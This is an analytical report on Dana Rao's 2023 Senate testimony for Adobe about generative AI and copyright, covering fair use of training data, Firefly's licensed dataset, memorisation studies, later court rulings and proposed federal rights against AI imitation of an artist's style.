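# Dana Rao's July 2023 Senate testimony for Adobe on AI and copyright

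## The hearing and the legal questions before it

On July 12, 2023, Dana Rao, then general counsel of the software company Adobe, testified to a subcommittee of the United States Senate about generative AI and copyright. A generative AI model is software that produces new images, text or sound from a typed instruction, called a prompt. Developers make these models by processing large collections of existing works, many under copyright. In mid-2023 the courts had not settled whether this requires the copyright owners' permission. Rao asked Congress to support developers' access to these works and to give artists new protections, including a federal right against people who use AI to impersonate an artist's style or likeness.

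Three documents record the testimony. *Written Testimony of Dana Rao* (Rao, 2023) sets out the full case in eight pages. The printed transcript, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), contains the spoken version and the exchanges with senators. Afterwards Senator Thom Tillis sent the witnesses written questions, which the Senate calls questions for the record, and Rao answered all 18 in *Questions from Senator Tillis for Dana Rao* (2023). Those answers are undated, but another witness's parallel set, *Response to questions from Senator Tillis for Mr. Ben Brooks* (Brooks, 2023), is dated August 2023. Rao copied whole paragraphs from the written statement into the answers, so agreement between the two adds little evidence. The new material is in a handful of replies, mainly on liability, disclosure of training data and Adobe's reasons for using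 licensed images.

### The hearing

Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, chaired the Subcommittee on Intellectual Property, and Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, was its ranking minority member. The hearing ran from 3:03 to 4:40 p.m. and was the subcommittee's second on AI in two months. The first dealt with patents, innovation and competition, according to Coons's *Senator Coons chairs second Judiciary IP Subcommittee hearing on artificial intelligence* (2023). Tillis considered copyright more pressing because creative workers already faced "immediate and acute challenges" from AI.

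Coons opened by playing "AI, AI", a song set to the tune of "New York, New York". ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had written the lyrics in the style of the original, and a second AI tool had used Frank Sinatra's recordings to reproduce his voice and phrasing. The rights holders had given permission.

After the clip, Coons asked whether ChatGPT had infringed the copyright in "New York, New York" by writing lyrics in its style. He also asked whether he or the music tool had violated Sinatra's rights by mimicking the voice, and said they had not in this case, given the permission. His other questions were whether the new song could be copyrighted and, more broadly, whether developers infringe copyright when they train models on protected works.

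Copyright law governs the questions about the lyrics and the training. The right of publicity, which exists only in state law, governs the question about the voice. Both largely exclude a singer's or painter's general style, as distinct from a particular song or picture, and Rao's proposed federal right was meant to fill that gap.

### The witnesses and their interests

Five witnesses testified, and four of them had a direct stake in what Congress might do.

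Ben Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion. He argued that training is covered by fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Stability had trained the model on about two billion images from the internet, and Brooks acknowledged that it had no arrangement to pay for them. The company let owners opt out of future training and had received requests covering more than 160 million images.

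Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, testified as an expert on fair use. He said that training on copyrighted works is usually fair use as long as the model's output does not resemble those works too closely, and he advised Congress against a major overhaul of copyright law.

Jeffrey Harleston, general counsel of Universal Music Group, took the opposite view, that developers should obtain consent and a licence before training on anyone's work. Universal already licenses music to streaming services and other digital platforms, and saw no reason to treat AI companies differently. He also wanted a federal right of publicity.

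Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who helped design the look of Marvel's Doctor Strange, asked for consent, credit, compensation and transparency. Her prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz* (2023), rejected opt-out schemes and argued that developers should use only works whose owners had opted in. In *The end of the beginning*, Butterick, one of her lawyers, recounts filing suit in January 2023 for Ortiz and two other artists against AI image companies including Stability AI. Ortiz and Brooks therefore came to the hearing from opposite sides of a pending case.

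That case is still pending. The parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026) lists Ortiz among eight named plaintiffs, with Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway as defendants. The judge has scheduled a hearing for September 29, 2027 on whether the artists can sue as a class and whether either side can win without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). There is no trial date.

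Adobe had interests on both sides of the argument. It sells Photoshop, Illustrator and Premiere to millions of creative workers, some of whom feared that AI would imitate them and take their income. It had also become a generative AI developer in March 2023, when it launched its Firefly image models. On the day of the hearing, Axios (2023) reported that Adobe wanted both to protect creators and to keep new AI rules from going too far.

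Some of Rao's proposals suited Adobe. The right against impersonation would make the person who misused an AI tool liable, and Rao thought that contracts between toolmakers and their customers should usually settle the toolmaker's own liability. The tag for refusing training relied on technology that Adobe had developed, although the underlying standard is open and free. The request for access to data served Adobe less clearly, because Firefly drew on the company's own stock of licensed photographs and competitors without such a library had more to gain from open access.

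Four senators questioned Rao. Coons asked whether relying on licensed images had made Firefly worse, and later asked about the right of publicity. Alex Padilla asked how Adobe could avoid bias with a restricted dataset. Amy Klobuchar asked whether developers can build sophisticated models without using copyrighted material they lack consent to use, and Tillis asked the panel whether consumers should know when a machine made a work. Marsha Blackburn, who spoke most forcefully for artists, and Mazie Hirono, who pressed Brooks on payment, questioned the other witnesses and did not test Adobe's account.

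Rao, a former patent attorney who joined Adobe from Microsoft in 2012, left in September 2024, according to Adobe's author page, *Dana Rao*. Gloria Chen ran the legal department in the interim, according to Global Legal Post's *Photoshop-maker Adobe taps streaming platform Roku for next legal chief*, and Louise Pentland became chief legal officer in 2025. Pentland held that role when Adobe backed the CREATOR Act, a June 2026 House bill on AI imitation of visual artists.

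### What copyright protects and what it leaves out

Copyright lets authors control who may copy, adapt and distribute their original works. It covers expression, meaning the particular words, lines, colours or notes they chose, but anyone may use the underlying idea. In Rao's example, nobody can own the idea of a book, but copyright protects a painting of one as expression.

Rao applied the same distinction to the prompt "cat driving a 1950s car through the desert". The prompt supplies an idea but does not specify whether the cat is a Siamese or a tabby, whether the car is a convertible or a pickup, or how many cactuses stand beside the road. The model fills in those details, so on Rao's reasoning the person who typed the prompt has not supplied the expression and may have no copyright in the raw image.

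Copyright does not protect style, the recognisable manner that runs through an artist's work, such as a palette, a way of handling light or a habit of composition. The Copyright Act excludes ideas, concepts and methods, and courts generally treat style the same way, because owning a style would mean owning a whole way of painting. An artist who sues for infringement must identify a particular work and show that the defendant copied protected parts of it.

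Ortiz estimated that users of three image generators had entered the name of the Polish illustrator Greg Rutkowski in prompts about 400,000 times by December 2022. A new fantasy scene in his style may compete with his work without resembling any one of his paintings closely enough to infringe copyright. The plaintiffs in Ortiz's lawsuit, including Rutkowski, have also turned to trademark law. They allege that Midjourney misappropriated their trade dress, the distinctive look of a product, by generating images in their styles.

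Even where someone has copied protected expression, the copying may be lawful as fair use. Congress wrote the doctrine into the Copyright Act of 1976, which tells courts to consider four factors:

- The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. A transformative use, one that gives the copied material a new purpose or character, weighs towards fair use.
- The nature of the copied work. Imaginative works, such as paintings, get stronger protection than factual ones.
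- How much of the work the user copied, and how important that part was.
- The effect on the market for the original, or on its value.

Courts weigh the four fair use factors together, case by case, so the result is hard to predict for a new technology. Rao relied on the first factor, the purpose and character of the use, arguing that a model is a software program and so very different from the images used to train it. Ortiz's complaint that developers had used artists' work "to compete with us directly in our own markets" bears on the fourth, the effect on the market for the original work.

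The right of publicity lets a person control commercial use of their name, image or voice. Klobuchar said that roughly half the states have such laws, and Harleston objected that they vary from state to state. Ortiz added that claims under them are often difficult to pursue, either because federal copyright law overrides them or because defendants invoke state laws that protect public speech. Even a strong right of publicity would not ordinarily cover the look of a painting.

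### How developers train an image model

In his written statement, Rao gave senators a simplified account of how a model is trained. The developer starts with hundreds of millions of images and labels describing their contents. A feedback process then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces in response to a prompt, until the results are satisfactory.

A developer trains a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion roughly as follows. The developer adds random noise to a picture, such as one of a cat, and has the model estimate the noise. The software measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Over many repetitions, the weights come to reflect patterns in how cats, cars and deserts look and which words accompany them. When a user enters the cat prompt, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in steps,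 guided by the words, until a picture appears. It can do this even if the training data contains no photograph of a cat driving a car.

Rao called the result a new image, "hallucinated" from the prompt and not a composite of stored copies. This fairly describes how such images are usually made, but not every output. Ortiz cited research from the University of Maryland and New York University that found close reproductions of training images at an estimated rate of 1.88%. The researchers searched only a small fraction of the training data, so the true rate may be higher. Ortiz also showed Steve McCurry's photograph "Afghan Girl" beside a Midjourney image of the same subject.

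Rao wrote that developers ingest images "for their underlying facts", a legally significant description because copyright does not protect facts or ideas. It assumes part of what the courts have to decide and omits the copying that comes first. Sag, who thought training was usually lawful, told the senators that developers make copies when they assemble and prepare the collection, and that this is the step that requires a fair use defence. Tillis later asked Rao in writing how many copies developers make and at what stages. Rao's one-sentence reply, that Adobe had used licensed data for the first Firefly model, did not answer the question.

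### Rao's requests to Congress

Rao asked Congress to support access to data for AI, whether through fair use or by other means. He wanted the government to back a "Do Not Train" tag in a file's metadata, which artists could use to refuse to have their work used for training, and to require platforms to preserve the metadata that credits creators. He also proposed a federal right, with damages set by statute, against people who intentionally and commercially use AI to impersonate an artist's work. He suggested that a federal right of publicity could deal with copied likenesses. He said works that combine human and AI expression should qualify for copyright if the creator can show which parts are human.

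## Training data: fair use and Adobe's licensed alternative

Rao argued that AI developers need large amounts of data and that training on copyrighted images would usually be fair use. Adobe said it had trained Firefly on images it was entitled to use, so it did not test that legal claim. Firefly therefore became evidence in the dispute over whether other developers could train their models the same way.

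### The case for access to data

In the written statement, Rao compared a model to a person who cannot draw a car because they have never learned what one is. A model that learns from too few examples makes similar mistakes, and it repeats any imbalance in its examples. If every lawyer in the training data is a man, the model will tend to draw a man when a user types "lawyer", although women make up more than half of law school graduates. Rao concluded that governments should support access to data.

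More data usually helps, but only if it supplies what the smaller collection lacked. Another million pictures of male lawyers would not make up for a lack of female ones. Brooks told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Stability AI, which drew on the open web, had also filtered an initial 5 billion images for content, bias and quality to reach the 2 billion it used.

The need for data also doesn't settle who should pay for it. In the written answers, Rao asked for access "through fair use or other means", which could include licensing. He noted that Japan, China, the United Kingdom and the European Union had taken steps to loosen their copyright rules for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Those rules vary in scope. Britain's 2014 exception covers only non-commercial uses, as Sag (2023) explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*,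 and commercial users in the EU must respect opt-outs.

### Training as a transformative use

Rao separated two copyright questions, one of which was whether a model's output infringes the copyright in an image used to train it. He based his answer on his description of training as extracting facts.

The other question was whether developers may train a model on someone else's image without permission. Rao wrote that such training "would typically be considered a transformative use", because a program is so different from a picture. He accepted that fair use becomes uncertain if the model's output is substantially similar to a work in the training data. He expected the courts or Congress to decide both questions. In his spoken testimony, he only listed them as unresolved.

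This argument is weakest where it compares a program to a picture. The first fair use factor concerns the purpose of a use, and a company can use a model's weights to supply illustrations to a painter's own customers, even though the weights look nothing like a painting. Two months before the hearing, the Supreme Court had ruled on that factor in Warhol v. Goldsmith. Andy Warhol's foundation had licensed his portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine. The Court held that this use served much the same purpose as the photograph Warhol had worked from, and that the new look he gave it was not enough to make the factor favor the foundation.

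Sag had a more developed argument, which he called non-expressive use. Courts had allowed companies to copy whole works to run search engines, detect plagiarism and reverse engineer software, because the copying did not convey the author's expression to a new audience. Sag put training in the same category because a model usually learns abstract patterns that copyright does not protect.

Sag wrote that the non-expressive rationale for fair use fails if ordinary, foreseeable use of a model produces infringing copies, and that outside non-commercial research there is no obvious substitute for it. He also thought courts might count it against a commercial developer if it had taken books from "shadow libraries", websites that distribute pirated copies.

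Blackburn asked Sag whether training could still be fair use when the output replaces or competes with human work. Sag replied that the test should be whether the developer takes too much of an artist's original expression, and that "commercial replacement should not be the test". He pointed to the reverse engineering cases, in which courts let companies copy software to build competing products that contained none of the protected code.

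The Copyright Alliance disputed this on behalf of copyright owners in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Senate IP Subcommittee’s AI Hearing*. It argued that Sag gave too much weight to transformation and too little to substitution, which the Supreme Court had stressed in *Warhol*. Judges have since disagreed on the same point.

### Whether models contain copies

Sag acknowledged that models sometimes reproduce pictures from their training data, which Rao's account of training makes seem unlikely. Computer scientists call such copying memorisation and treat it as a fault. It is more likely when the training data contains many duplicates of a work, when an image has a distinctive caption, or when the model is large relative to its data. Sag also described a "Snoopy problem", in which a model trained on many pictures of a famous cartoon character such as Snoopy learns the character's consistent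 features and can then produce a recognisable and probably infringing version without copying any one picture.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) had measured memorisation in Stable Diffusion before the hearing. The researchers chose 350,000 of the most heavily duplicated images in the model's training data and generated 500 pictures from each caption. They recovered about 100 near-identical copies, a tiny share even of the images most likely to be memorised. The 1.88% estimate that Ortiz cited came from a looser test of similarity.

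The more recent evidence of memorisation is strongest for language models, which Rao's account of image training did not cover. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues found that the largest models they tested had not memorised most books, but that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues recovered about three-quarters of that novel from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without having to bypass its safeguards.

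Rao's description is therefore accurate for most works but not for some, often famous ones that appear many times in the data. In a May 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office concluded that where a model has memorised protected expression, its weights may count as an infringing copy. On that view, both the developer who collected the data and anyone who copies or distributes the model may need a legal defence.

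Adobe had moderators filter the images again before adding them to Firefly's dataset, to keep copyrighted or branded material out of the output. This should reduce the Snoopy problem, although Rao gave no figures for how well it worked.

### Consent and licensing at scale

Brooks defended Stability's use of unlicensed images with an argument similar to Rao's. He compared training to a person visiting an art gallery to learn to draw, and doubted that recent AI models would have been possible without fair use. He said that scale and diversity made the models safe and effective.

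Ortiz rejected the comparison with human learning. Artists study other people's pictures, she wrote, but they also bring technical knowledge and their own lives to the work, whereas a model depends entirely on its training data. She told the senators that artists wanted developers to start again with public domain works and license anything else. Her demands for consent, credit and compensation depend on her demand for transparency, because artists cannot negotiate over a use they do not know about.

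Hirono asked Harleston whether licensing could work when models learn from billions of items. Harleston said it could. Every song involves at least two sets of rights, one in the recording and one in the composition, and the music industry has built systems to identify the owners of both. Streaming services already take in millions of licensed songs a week. He added that AI companies would negotiate licenses only once they understood that unlicensed training was unlawful.

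The music industry shows that bulk licensing is practical where a few large companies hold most of the rights and keep good records. Licensing pictures on the open web is harder because they have millions of owners, many of them amateurs, and often nothing in the file identifies the owner. A developer could still license large photo libraries, as Adobe did, but would end up with a different and narrower collection. Harleston and Ortiz also said that some artists would refuse at any price, so a licensing system would have to let them say no.

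### Firefly as evidence

When Coons asked about the cost of relying on licensed data, Rao said Adobe had to "put more computer science behind it" to reach the quality it wanted. Tillis later asked in writing whether the policy put Adobe at a competitive disadvantage. Rao did not answer directly, but acknowledged that the narrower dataset had required extra engineering, testing and work to reduce bias. He urged the government to support access to data, especially where developers cannot easily obtain a large licensed collection.

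When Padilla pressed him on bias, Rao agreed there was "a tension in the system" between using more data and avoiding infringement. Adobe's ethics team had run hundreds of test prompts through Firefly, and the first time they typed "lawyer", the model produced only white men. Rao said a developer can correct this by adding more varied images or by using filters that change the mix of results. The example supports his warning about narrow data. It also shows that a developer can address bias without scraping the web, although Rao presented no before-and-after measurements.

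When Klobuchar asked whether developers could manage without works used without their owners' consent, Rao answered "Absolutely" and cited Firefly. The Copyright Alliance took Adobe's experience as proof that licensing is no barrier to AI development. Firefly shows that a commercially useful image generator can be built without such works. But Adobe already owned a large stock photography business. A start-up might not be able to do the same, and Firefly does not show that anyone could build a leading language model this way. Rao cited Firefly's popularity with customers as evidence of its quality but did not compare it with rival models.

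Rao also gave inconsistent accounts of what Firefly had learned from:

| Where Rao described the training data | What he said it contained |
|---|---|
| Written statement | Adobe Stock only; other sources might follow |
| Spoken opening | Adobe Stock, openly licensed content and public domain works |
| Answer to Coons | Adobe Stock only, for the version then on the web |
| Written answers on Adobe's opt-in policy and on licensing | Adobe Stock only |
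| Written answers on record-keeping and on Adobe's approach | Adobe Stock, openly licensed content and public domain works |

The written answers give both descriptions of the first version of the model, so a difference between versions does not explain the discrepancy. All three sources may be lawful to use, but Ortiz had complained that "openly licensed works" was a vague category, and senators could not tell from Rao's evidence whether the first Firefly model was trained on any.

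Tillis asked whether AI companies should have to publish records of everything they train on. Rao replied that developers may not know exactly what is in a dataset assembled from other datasets, and that some models update continually as people use them. He suggested that any disclosure requirement cover only the names of datasets, if they have names, or an accurate description of the types of data, such as user data or public domain works.

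Sag, in *Answers to Questions*, wanted much more from developers who rely on fair use. They would have to keep a record of every copyrighted work they copied, including those they later discarded, and publish a summary. If they did not publish the full list, they would have to give people an easy way to check whether their works were in it, and a government agency could audit the data. Sag would have exempted works used with the owner's permission.

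Stability had not asked for permission to use its training data, but it was more open than Adobe about what that data contained. Brooks said that anyone could search Stable Diffusion's source dataset for a name or an image URL. According to Ortiz, Adobe had refused to disclose the full contents of Firefly's training dataset.

### Later challenges to Adobe's account

Ortiz also questioned whether Adobe had obtained meaningful consent. She cited media reports that Adobe had never asked Adobe Stock contributors to opt in to AI training and had given them no way to opt out. In a written question, Tillis nevertheless described Adobe's policy as "opt-in", and Rao did not correct him. A photographer who licensed pictures to Stock years earlier may have given Adobe the legal right to train AI on them without expecting it to.

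Ortiz also warned that Adobe might have trained Firefly on AI-generated images. In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of Firefly's training images came from other AI generators, including Midjourney, and Adobe confirmed the figure. Contributors had uploaded the images to Adobe Stock, which accepts AI-generated work. Adobe replied that it moderates every image submitted to Stock, including those made with AI.

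Bloomberg's report does not establish that Adobe infringed anyone's copyright. But Adobe's licences for the Midjourney images came from the people who typed the prompts, not from the artists whose work trained Midjourney, which is a defendant in Ortiz's lawsuit over unlicensed training. The episode also shows a gap in Rao's disclosure proposal, because "licensed images from Adobe Stock" accurately described the type of data without indicating that it included Midjourney images.

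In 2025 Adobe began offering other companies' models in the Firefly app, including image generators from OpenAI and Google. Adobe says it designed Firefly to be commercially safe, but that claim applies only to its own models. Adobe did not choose the training data for its partners' models, so a picture made in the Firefly app no longer necessarily comes from a model trained on licensed work.

In December 2025 the author Elizabeth Lyon filed a proposed class action alleging that Adobe had used pirated books, including hers, to train SlimLM, a small language model for working with documents on phones. According to her complaint, the books came from SlimPajama, a public dataset that includes a pirated collection known as Books3. The allegations do not concern Firefly. If Lyon proves them, they would show that Adobe did not hold all its generative models to the standard Rao described.

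### What courts have decided since

The main rulings on generative AI came in June 2025, from two federal judges in San Francisco. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that using books to train Anthropic's Claude models was highly transformative and a fair use. The authors who sued had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies. But Alsup ruled that fair use did not cover the permanent library Anthropic had built from millions of pirated books, much as Sag had suggested a court might. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, and the court approved the deal in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). The settlement resolved the claims over pirated copies and did not overturn Alsup's ruling on training.

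Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in Kadrey v. Meta. He too found the training highly transformative, but thought developers would often lose such cases because of market dilution. On this theory, a model harms authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if none of them copies a particular book. Meta won because the 13 authors had produced almost no evidence that this was happening to them. Alsup had dismissed the same theory, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces more competing books.

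The Copyright Office had endorsed market dilution a month earlier, in the report that discussed memorisation. It said that training on a large and varied dataset will often be transformative, but that commercial developers go beyond fair use when they copy vast numbers of works to make content that competes with those works, especially if they obtained them illegally. It also counted lost licensing income as a harm where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. The Office's views do not bind courts, but they are much closer to Blackburn's 2023 position than to Sag's.

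The first appeal ruling on AI training and fair use came on September 29, 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Ross Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, and framed the questions in them using thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves held for the Third Circuit appeals court that this was not fair use, because Ross meant to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

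The decision counts against Rao's central argument. Ross's search engine was also a software program, quite unlike the headnotes used to train it, and it showed users only passages from judges' opinions, with no text copied from the headnotes. The court still rejected Ross's fair use defense.

Developers of generative AI can point to differences between their cases and Ross's. *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) notes that Ross's system did not generate new content, that the headnotes were less creative than most works in other AI cases, and that the two products competed more directly. The court called the dispute "an ordinary copyright case". *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, argues that the reasoning still threatens generative AI companies.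 Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect other litigants to test the ruling's reach almost immediately.

Both San Francisco judges in the generative AI cases agreed with Rao that training is "typically" transformative. This has proved less decisive than he implied, because developers also have to show that they obtained the works lawfully and, before some judges, that their models do not undercut the market for those works. Both rulings concerned books and language models. Ortiz's case, which deals with image generators like the one Rao described to the senators, has not yet reached a fair use ruling.

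## The proposed right against AI imitation of an artist's style

Even if courts required AI developers to license all their training data, an illustrator would have little recourse against someone who used a fully licensed model to copy the illustrator's style. To address this, Rao proposed a Federal Anti-Impersonation Right, or FAIR. He offered it as an idea for Congress to develop and described its scope differently at different points in his evidence.

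### The argument for FAIR

The case that Rao made in the written statement comes down to four claims:

1. People can use AI to reproduce an artist's style and sell the results in direct competition with the artist, who loses income.
2. Copyright may not stop them, because it does not cover style.
3. The person who imitates an artist intentionally and for commercial gain is at fault and should be liable.
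4. Artists would find it hard to prove what they had lost, so courts should be able to award statutory damages, which are sums fixed by law that need no such proof.

Rao gave no figures for the income artists were losing to imitators. According to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Federal Right of Publicity Takes Center Stage in Senate Hearing on AI*, Ortiz feared that people would type her name into a generator instead of hiring her. FAIR would address that, but it would not stop a studio from replacing its concept artists with generic AI pictures, because those pictures don't imitate any particular artist.

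Rao also offered FAIR as an answer to complaints about training. Tillis asked in writing which licensing arrangements had worked for both AI companies and copyright owners. Rao replied that he had seen none that appeared to solve the problem of paying creators, and argued that developers should have access to data while artists gained a remedy against imitators. Under this proposal, an artist whose work helped train a model would receive nothing unless somebody used AI to imitate them and the artist sued.

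Adobe had a commercial reason to want protection for style. It was working with artists to test a model that would let customers pay to make images in a participating artist's style. Customers would have less reason to pay if they could lawfully sell imitations made with another tool.

### Style, likeness and ordinary people

Rao kept style and likeness separate in the written statement, but told Coons at the hearing that FAIR would cover both and "would apply to everybody", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. In later written answers, Rao again described a right for artists.

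Rao was building on a point from Sag, who had just urged Congress to protect people with no commercially valuable reputation from deepfakes, realistic AI imitations of a real person's face or voice. But Rao still wanted to target people who impersonate others for "some commercial benefit". If a student made a deepfake of a classmate and posted it to humiliate them, the classmate would be among the "everybody" who could sue, but would probably lose because the student neither made money from it nor intended to.

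Harleston thought commercial gain was the wrong standard for famous people too. Deepfakes had made Universal's artists appear to sing lyrics they would never have sung, and he said this could irreparably harm a career. The harm is the same whether or not the person who made the recording profits.

Brooks wanted clear rules against improper uses of a person's likeness, especially their voice, but distinguished these from "free experimentation with style". He told Coons that the lines were hard to draw and depended on what the user did with the result. Stability had an interest in this position, since its users were typing artists' names into prompts. Still, a single right covering both voice and style would need two different tests, because a voice usually identifies one person and many painters may share a palette. Rao suggested that Congress could work out the test in six months.

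The witnesses also disagreed about damages. Sag opposed statutory damages as "a honeypot for opportunistic lawyers" and preferred injunctions and compensation for proven losses. Under his approach, an illustrator who could not show which commissions they had lost might win a case and recover almost nothing. His warning applies more to style than to voices, because a fixed minimum award gives defendants a reason to settle even weak claims if nobody is sure where a style begins and ends.

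Rao wanted contracts to settle most questions of toolmakers' liability. Such contracts can protect customers, and Adobe had promised to cover enterprise customers against claims over images made with Firefly. But they do not protect an illustrator whose style is imitated, because the illustrator is not a party to them.

### From FAIR to PADRA

Rao expanded on the proposal that September in an Adobe blog post, *The FAIR Act* (2023), which concentrated on artists and style. In passages quoted by The Fashion Law, Rao wrote that people should remain free to explore someone's style, build on it in a unique way and sell the result under their own name. FAIR would apply to someone who typed an artist's name into a prompt and passed off the output as the artist's work for money. Neither example covers the common case of a seller who uses the artist's name in the prompt but tells buyers that the artist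 had no part in the picture.

*Adobe wants victims of GenAI impersonation to sue the impersonator* (Meyer, 2023) reports that Rao also claimed Firefly's training data kept it from being especially prone to imitating styles. But some of the AI-generated pictures in that data may have imitated living artists.

In December 2024, Adobe welcomed Representative Darrell Issa's *Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024), or PADRA, in *An artist's style is precious* (Adobe, 2024). The bill would have amended trademark law, which lets people sue over goods that mislead buyers about who made or endorsed them. It covered AI replicas of a living person's face, voice, and any characteristic of their creative works that the relevant market associates only with them. If a seller used such a replica on goods, the court would presume that it was likely to confuse buyers unless the seller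 proved otherwise.

PADRA gave artists less than Rao had asked for. It covered only replicas that were identical to the original characteristic or substantially indistinguishable from it, and it added no statutory damages. It also exempted creative works with a mainly expressive purpose, which sellers of art prints might have tried to use as a defense. *House Introduces Its Companion Version of NO FAKES Act* (Rothman, 2024) had described an earlier draft as narrower and more targeted than the NO FAKES Act, a rival bill on voices and faces. PADRA lapsed when that Congress ended, two weeks after Issa introduced it.

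### What the CREATOR Act would do

Representatives Beth Van Duyne, Yvette Clarke and Valerie Foushee introduced the *CREATOR Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on June 2, 2026. Adobe, the Graphic Artists Guild and the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, endorsed the bill, according to a statement from Van Duyne's office.

The bill would give visual artists control over the sale and public distribution of any "stylistic impersonation" of them. An image would have to meet three conditions to count as one:

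- AI generated all of it or a material part of it.
- Someone intentionally prompted, configured or marketed the AI system to emulate the "distinctive visual characteristics" that the public associates with the artist.
- The image reproduces a combination of those characteristics in a way that is likely either to mislead a reasonable viewer about its source or approval, or to affect the market for the artist's work.

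Because an effect on the market is enough, a seller could be liable even if every print carried a label saying the artist had nothing to do with it. That goes further than PADRA, which made liability depend on confusion.

The distinctive characteristics are visual elements that, taken together, appear consistently in the artist's public work and that people associate with the artist. The artist does not have to be famous or register a style, but an illustrator who has a small following or changes style from job to job may have trouble proving the association. The bill covers only still images.

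A seller would be liable only if they knew, or deliberately avoided confirming, that the image met the definition of stylistic impersonation. This standard is demanding because a seller who admits using an artist's name could still argue that they did not expect the images to mislead anyone or affect the artist's sales.

Companies that make general-purpose AI systems would be liable only if they both intentionally configured the system to imitate a specific artist and expressly marketed it as able to do so. Neither the system's ability to imitate the artist nor the independent actions of its users would be enough to make the company liable.

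A website that hosts users' images would be liable only if it knowingly failed to act quickly after a valid takedown notice or a court order. The user could contest a removal, and the site could then restore the image after 10 to 14 business days unless the artist's side had gone to court. Anyone who knowingly misrepresented an image as a stylistic impersonation would owe at least $5,000, plus the other side's losses and legal fees.

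Some press reports made the bill sound much tougher on AI companies than it is. *New Law Would Give Artists Sweeping Protections Against AI Stealing Their Work* (Landymore) and *This New Law Could Finally Give Artists Legal Protection Against AI Theft* (My Modern Met) reported that artists could sue AI platforms for allowing users to imitate them. *Congress wants artists to own their aesthetic* (Mak, 2026) referred more carefully to platforms that "knowingly allow" it. That phrase describes a website that ignores a valid notice, but not a company whose general-purpose model produced the picture.

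An artist who won could get an injunction and choose between recovering actual losses plus the imitator's profits and taking statutory damages. Statutory damages would be $10,000 to $100,000 for each work, or $50,000 to $150,000 if the violation was wilful and involved intentional targeting. Liability already requires knowledge and a deliberate attempt to emulate someone, so it is unclear which cases belong in the lower range. The bill does not provide for winning artists to recover their legal fees, so whether a lawyer will take the case may depend on the minimum award.

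Artists could not use the new right to sue solely over how a developer trained a model, although they could still bring copyright claims. Under a related clause, a model's ability to produce images resembling an artist's work is not evidence that the developer trained it on that work. The clause is not expressly limited to suits under the CREATOR Act, so developers might also cite it against artists in copyright cases. Artists could reply that the bill elsewhere leaves copyright protection unchanged.

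### Can a court define a style?

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Mak that "style" can mean the conventions of a genre or the features that make someone's creations recognisably theirs. Mark Lee, an intellectual property lawyer quoted by Landymore, thought the idea was too ambiguous for the law to be enforceable.

To address this, the bill requires a consistent combination of elements and excludes general influence, genre conventions and historical movements. Van Duyne, in Axios' *Bipartisan members introduce new bill to protect creators from AI style theft*, described an "ordinary observer test", under which an ordinary person could easily recognise the imitation. For an illustrator with an unmistakable look, a court could apply the test by comparing the disputed prints with the illustrator's published work. Lee's objection is more persuasive for the many artists whose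 work resembles their peers'.

The drafting is unclear about whether an artist could claim a genre. One clause excludes genres, methods and common styles that are "not publicly associated with the work of a visual artist". An artist could read that as permission to claim a whole genre once the public links it to them. But a later clause rules out exclusive rights over genres without that qualification.

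Grimmelmann acknowledged that the bill is "very intent focused" but warned that, without a fair use exception, it could punish someone who starts from an artist's style and makes something more original. The exclusions cover criticism, teaching, news, documentary uses, parody aimed at the artist and incidental resemblance, but none covers a work simply because it is new. A work that differed enough from the artist's style would fall outside the definition, but its creator would have to guess how different it had to be.

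Landymore also asked whether companies such as Disney could use the law to tighten their control. The right would first belong to a human artist, who could assign it in writing, so a publisher or studio could require the assignment as a condition of a commission. The company could then decide who may make AI images in the artist's style.

### A worked example

Suppose a seller types a living illustrator's name into a general-purpose image generator, makes five designs and sells prints of them online without permission.

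FAIR, as Rao described it, would apply to this case because the seller used AI to imitate the illustrator intentionally and for money. The seller would owe statutory damages, though Rao never specified the amount. If the company behind the generator were liable at all, it would be liable to the seller under their contract.

Under the CREATOR Act, the illustrator would first have to show which characteristics the public associates with her. The prompt would be evidence of intent, though she might have to sue before she could see it. She would then have to show that the prints reproduce those characteristics, that they are likely to mislead viewers or affect her market, and that the seller knew this or avoided finding out. If she succeeded, statutory damages for the five designs would total $50,000 to $500,000, or $250,000 to $750,000 in the higher range, regardless of how many prints the seller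 had sold. The generator's maker would owe nothing. The online shop would have to remove the listings after a valid notice.

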